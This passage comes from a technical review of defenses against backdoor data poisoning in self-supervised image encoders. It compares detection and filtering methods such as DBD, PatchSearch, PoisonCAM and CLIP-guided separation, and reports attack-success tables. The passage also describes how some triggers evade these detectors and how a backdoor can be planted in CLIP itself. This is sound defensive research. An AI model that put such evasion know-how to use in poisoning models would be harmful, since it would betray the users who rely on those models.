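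That last stage could help, because it changes the encoder. In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a backdoored encoder on a small set of labeled images without triggers. Attack success was 34.5 percent when they trained only a head and 13.9 percent when they fine-tuned the whole network. In DBD, however, the triggered cats could stay in the training data with the label "cat", which would keep reinforcing the link between the trigger and that label.

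### DBD run in full against CTRL

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, tested the full DBD defense against CTRL, the frequency-pattern attack on unlabeled data. They poisoned half of the target class in CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded 95.9 percent of the time against ordinary supervised training and 57.8 percent against DBD, with clean accuracy of about 92 percent.

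On its own, this would suggest that DBD offers only partial protection when the attack targets the encoder. But Xu and colleagues also found that DBD failed against attacks it had stopped in other researchers' tests. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) reports a separate rerun of DBD on CIFAR-10. Attack success under DBD, in percent, was:

| Attack | Huang and colleagues | *Training with More Confidence* | Xu and colleagues |
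|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.96 | 1.25 | 2.6 |
| WaNet | 0.39 | 0.95 | 2.6 |
| Blended | 1.73 | 1.96 | 100 |
| Label-consistent | 0.34 | 1.87 | 98.3 |
| SIG (faint wave pattern, true labels) | Not tested | 1.51 | 97.5 |
| CTRL | Not tested | Not tested | 57.8 |

The poisoning rate may explain part of the difference for the label-consistent attack, since Huang and colleagues altered a quarter of the target class and Xu and colleagues altered half. It can't explain the Blended result, because both groups poisoned 5 percent of the data. One study may have used a stronger overlay, or the two implementations of DBD may have differed.

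Most of the figures are close to either zero or 100 percent, which fits Wang and colleagues' suspicion that DBD's repeated ranking can amplify the effect of a few poisoned images in the trusted half. If so, small differences in setup could decide whether DBD stops an attack completely or not at all.

The 57.8 percent figure therefore shows that CTRL can survive DBD, but not that the contrastive encoder was responsible. The network could also have learned the trigger from the true labels during fine-tuning, as it did in ordinary supervised training. Xu and colleagues report only the final result, which doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

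### Detectors lose power on contrastive encoders

Li and colleagues applied several older detectors to their supervised and contrastive attacks. Activation clustering failed to identify the target class after SimCLR training, because some clean classes split into two groups more distinctly than the target class did.

They also tested SCAn, which uses some clean images to learn how features normally vary within a class and then looks for a class that fits a mixture of two groups better than one. A third method was ABL, the defense that sets aside images with unusually low early loss. The share of poisoned images that each method found, in percent, was:

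| Method and setting | Trigger | Supervised | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL, 1% of images set aside | Frequency pattern | 92.8 | 2.4 |
| ABL, 20% of images set aside | Frequency pattern | 99.8 | 63.6 |
| SCAn, 0.5% of clean images flagged | Frequency pattern | 63.0 | 28.0 |
| SCAn, 2% of clean images flagged | Frequency pattern | 68.0 | 28.0 |
| SCAn, 0.5% of clean images flagged | Patch | 51.5 | 28.4 |
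| SCAn, 2% of clean images flagged | Patch | 85.5 | 76.7 |

SCAn loses much of its detection power on the frequency pattern but only a modest amount on the patch when it is allowed to flag 2 percent of clean images. ABL also does better than chance on SimCLR, since it sets aside 20 percent of the images and catches more than 20 percent of the poisoned ones.

Two methods that inspect the finished classifier did no better. STRIP, which checks whether a prediction stays the same when other images are overlaid on the input, detected 1.1 percent of triggered inputs while flagging 1 percent of clean ones, which is about chance level. Neural Cleanse found no backdoor in the SimCLR models. It found the patch in the supervised network, but its score for the frequency trigger was below the detection threshold there too, so its failure on that trigger isn't specific to contrastive training.

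The supervised column suggests training on the labels when they are available. If an attack uses only true labels, withholding them removes no false information and hides the fast learning that would expose the trigger. In tests by Xu and colleagues, ABL trained on the labels and reduced CTRL's success to 2.4 percent, although clean accuracy fell from 93.6 to 88.2 percent. ASD and D-BR, which like DBD try to avoid relying on the labels, left CTRL's success at 89.3 and 98.3 percent. But ABL left WaNet's success at 81.2 percent, so a defender who doesn't know the attack can't rely on early loss alone.

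### Filtering dense groups

Triggered images can form an unusually dense group even when they overlap the target class, so Li and colleagues tried removing the densest groups after SimCLR training. They found these groups with DBSCAN, a clustering method that joins points within a set distance of one another and requires a minimum number of points per group. They then trained a new encoder on the remaining images and measured attack success again.

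The table includes an estimate, calculated from their figures, of the percentage of remaining target-class images that still carried the trigger. The estimate assumes that the filter removed clean images evenly across classes. All figures except the minimum group size are percentages.

| Poisoning rate | Minimum group size | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed | Remaining target-class images with trigger | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
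|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 96.6 | 10.2 | 0.4 | 13.3 | 80.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 80.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 43.8 | 81.8 |
| 5 | 30 | 98.8 | 9.8 | 1.3 | 19.9 | 77.8 |
| 5 | 100 | 97.8 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 59.8 | 78.1 |

At the best setting, the attack nearly disappeared, since a clean model would probably score about 10 percent by Li and colleagues' count. But a different minimum group size left enough poisoned images for the attack to succeed about half the time. At 5 percent poisoning, removing 97.8 percent of the poisoned images wasn't enough, probably because the filter also removed half of the target class. The roughly 55 poisoned images left made up as large a share of that class as the roughly 100 left at the lower poisoning rate.

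OPTICS is a clustering method related to DBSCAN but less sensitive to its settings. At 1 percent poisoning, it found 99.6 percent of the poisoned images and removed no clean ones. It took 1.5 hours, while DBSCAN took about 10 seconds.

Pruning can help when the filter misses too much. The method Li and colleagues used calculates from the weights alone which channels could respond unusually strongly to small changes in their input, then removes them. Applied after the poorly tuned filter, it reduced attack success from 43.8 to 12.6 percent, with clean accuracy of 79.6 percent. The pruning threshold also needs careful tuning, because the range that worked was much narrower for the contrastive encoder than for the supervised one.

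Density filtering requires no outside data or model, but the defender must assume that poisoned images form a denser group than any natural images do. Near-duplicate photographs could also form dense groups, and the filter would remove them too. BadNets images that stay with their source classes would probably pass the filter, so density filtering would have to supplement the label checks in DBD.

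### Searching for the patch

PatchSearch, a defense by Tejankar and colleagues, searches for the trigger instead of the group that triggered images form. It first trains an encoder on the suspect images and sorts their features into 1,000 clusters. For a given image, it finds the small square that most affects which cluster the image is assigned to, pastes that square onto 1,000 other images, and counts how many move to the original image's cluster. A trigger should move many more of them than a piece of ordinary background would.

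PatchSearch scores a few images from each cluster at a time and repeatedly drops the least suspicious clusters, so it scores only about 6 percent of the dataset. It then uses the 20 highest-scoring squares as examples to train a detector, which checks every image. The defender removes the flagged images and trains a new encoder.

Tejankar and colleagues also tested i-CutMix, an augmentation that pastes random crops of other images into each training image. On ImageNet-100, using the attack by Saha and colleagues, the attack success rates in percent were:

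| Encoder and poisoning rate | No defense | i-CutMix | PatchSearch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B with MoCo-v3, 0.5% | 34.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| ViT-B with MoCo-v3, 1% | 51.2 | 8.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| ResNet-18 with MoCo-v2, 0.5% | 14.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| ResNet-18 with BYOL, 0.5% | 42.0 | 7.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

PatchSearch found about 98 percent of the poisoned images. Roughly half of the images it removed were clean, but removing them hardly affected clean accuracy. i-CutMix raised clean accuracy by about five points for the MoCo encoders, so it is attractive even to a defender who doesn't suspect an attack. Pasting black squares or random noise instead of image crops didn't weaken the attack. Tejankar and colleagues think real crops force the encoder to use the whole picture instead of one small region.

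PatchSearch can find an attack only if it works well enough on the encoder used for the search. The attack on ResNet-18 with MoCo-v2 was too weak to detect, so Tejankar and colleagues cleaned the data for that run with ViT-B, a more vulnerable encoder. A defender can do the same, since the encoder used to find poisoned images need not be the one deployed.

In *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023) found that only 10 percent of PatchSearch's top 20 squares contained the trigger when the target class was "Rottweiler", whereas Tejankar and colleagues had reported average accuracies of at least 96.5 percent. The attack succeeded 63.9 percent of the time, so a weak attack can't explain the difference.

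PoisonCAM covers random parts of each image and checks whether the image's cluster changes. For example, covering the trigger on a triggered Rottweiler image should affect its cluster assignment more than covering a patch of grass. PoisonCAM combines the results into a map of the likely trigger position, then tests the square there and trains a detector much as PatchSearch does. In the Rottweiler test, 95 percent of PoisonCAM's top 20 squares contained the trigger. Across ten target classes at 0.5 percent poisoning, average attack success was 38.8 percent without a defense, 4.8 percent with PatchSearch and 0.7 percent with PoisonCAM. PatchSearch did worst on the "laptop" class, where the attack succeeded 24.5 percent of the time.

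Both methods assume that the trigger is a small patch. A faint pattern over the whole image, like the one in CTRL, has no single square to find or cover. Tejankar and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their method.

PatchSearch can fail against small patches too. Chen, Gui and colleagues tested it against Noisy Alignment, their attack that also trains the encoder to ignore a triggered image's original subject. On ImageNet-100 with MoCo, PatchSearch removed 38,710 images, but these included only 46.3 percent of the roughly 650 poisoned ones. Removing that many images at random would have caught about 30 percent. The encoder trained on the remaining images still had an attack success rate of 61.0 percent, compared with 84.8 percent without the defense. With SimSiam, PatchSearch found 49.1 percent of the poisoned images, and attack success fell from 97.1 to 77.1 percent. The trigger patches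 were the same size as in the original PatchSearch tests, so size doesn't explain the failure. Chen, Gui and colleagues did not test PoisonCAM.

Changing the augmentation stopped the attack but made the encoder much less accurate. When every crop had to keep at least 80 percent of the image, attack success fell from 82.3 to 0.5 percent, and clean accuracy fell from 66.1 to 42.9 percent. The defense removed the differences between views that the attack exploits, but contrastive training also needs those differences to learn useful features.

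A defender may avoid some of the problem by using a label-free method that doesn't match views. Tejankar and colleagues trained a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, on poisoned data for four target classes. After fine-tuning on labels for 1 percent of the data, the model put about 2 percent of triggered images from other classes into the target class. Its clean accuracy was 65.7 percent, compared with 78.2 percent for a MoCo-v3 encoder protected by PatchSearch and i-CutMix. With labels for 10 percent of the data, the accuracy gap was less than one point. Fine-tuning may account for part of the low attack success, so this isn't clear evidence that masked training resists the attack.

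### Trusting clean images

Saha and colleagues proposed a defense that trains a new encoder to imitate the suspect one, using only clean images. Because the trigger is absent from these images, the new encoder has little chance to copy the backdoor. The defender no longer has to trust the whole dataset, but does have to trust whoever supplied or checked the clean part.

Imitation lowers clean accuracy more when the defender has fewer clean images. In a comparison by Tejankar and colleagues with 1 percent poisoning, it cut attack success from 34 percent to about 1 percent. But clean accuracy fell from 50.1 to 44.6 percent when the defender had clean images equal to a quarter of the dataset, and to 32.1 percent with only a twentieth. A defender who can verify a quarter of a very large web dataset may not need this defense. Imitation also cut the success rate of Noisy Alignment to below 1 percent,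 again with a considerable loss of clean accuracy.

### Borrowing CLIP as a second opinion

A defender can also use an encoder that never trained on the suspect images. Those images then can't corrupt the encoder, but a new network could still learn the trigger when fine-tuned on them. Xu and colleagues address both problems by combining a public CLIP model with an ordinary supervised network trained on the suspect data.

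Each image gets two scores of the form

$$s(x) = -\log p(y \mid x),$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives to the image's label. CLIP supplies one score and the supervised network, after five passes through the data, supplies the other. A high score from CLIP suggests a false label. A low score from the supervised network suggests a trigger that it learned quickly, even if the label is true.

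The method treats an image as suspicious if it is in the top 10 percent of CLIP scores or the bottom 10 percent of network scores. It treats an image as clean if it is outside both the top 20 percent of CLIP scores and the bottom 20 percent of network scores. The defender then fine-tunes the supervised network to preserve its predictions on the clean images. On the suspicious images, the fine-tuning moves its predictions away from the given labels and toward CLIP's predictions.

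Across eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate from 97.2 to 0.2 percent. CTRL's success rate fell to 0.1 percent. The whole procedure took 1,154 seconds, compared with 26,971 for DBD in the same tests.

The defender has to trust CLIP's publisher and the web data it was trained on. To test what happens if that trust is misplaced, Xu and colleagues put a BadNets backdoor in CLIP itself. All results are percentages.

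| Backdoor in CLIP | Success of the dataset's trigger | Success of CLIP's trigger | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different trigger | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.8 |
| Same trigger, different target class | 0.0 | 0.6 | 92.3 |
| Same trigger, same target class | 0.1 | 0.1 | 92.3 |

When the trigger and target class are the same, CLIP's predictions match the false labels, so they can't be used to detect them. The defense still works because the supervised network learns the patch quickly, which gives the poisoned images a low network score. This is good evidence that each check can catch poisoned images the other misses, but only when the trigger is one that supervised networks learn easily.

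The defense can fail when neither check works, as a test on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, showed. CLIP classified only 13.4 percent of the images correctly, barely better than chance for ten digits. The defense still reduced the success rate of Blended to 0.1 percent and that of CTRL to 8.6 percent, but BPP, which slightly coarsens an image's colors, succeeded every time. A backdoored CLIP might cause the same failure on ordinary photographs if its trigger was also hard to spot in the supervised network.

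### Comparing one encoder with several others

In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) consider a user who receives a finished encoder from an untrusted supplier and can't inspect its training data. Their defense compares the encoder's features for each new image with those from public encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2. It builds on the observation that separately trained large encoders tend to place the same images close together. If the suspect encoder represents a truck image containing the trigger as a cat, while the others still represent it as a truck, the mismatch is evidence of a backdoor.

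Features from different encoders have different coordinates, so the defender can't compare them directly. Chen, Dong and colleagues train a small network to compute an energy $E(z, r)$ from the suspect encoder's features $z$ and the reference features $r$. The energy should be low when both come from the same image and high when they come from different images. Training needs clean images but no labels or examples of the trigger. A related network can correct suspicious features by moving them toward values that fit the references.

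For an ideal energy function, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{different images}}[E] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{same image}}[E] \geq I(Z; R),$$

where $I(Z; R)$ is the mutual information between the suspect and reference features. The more the encoders normally agree, the larger the average gap between matching and mismatched features.

The theorem applies to mismatches between randomly chosen images, whereas a backdoor moves features toward one chosen class, and a weak contrastive backdoor may move them only part of the way. A triggered truck image whose features still partly resemble a truck's could have much lower energy than a random mismatch. The bound therefore explains why the method might work but doesn't guarantee that it will detect a particular attack.

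With this method, the user has to trust the publishers of the reference encoders and the source of the clean images instead of one supplier. Using several reference encoders should make it harder for one bad publisher to defeat the defense. But these encoders may have trained on some of the same web images, so one attacker could influence several of them without controlling any publisher. Chen, Gui and colleagues cite work in which altering as little as one millionth of the training data made a contrastive model misclassify a triggered image.

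Some triggers could avoid detection even if every reference encoder is clean. Clean encoders represented images with Sun and colleagues' triggers as members of the target class. If the reference encoders do the same with a triggered image, their representations will match the suspect encoder's, and the comparison will show nothing unusual.
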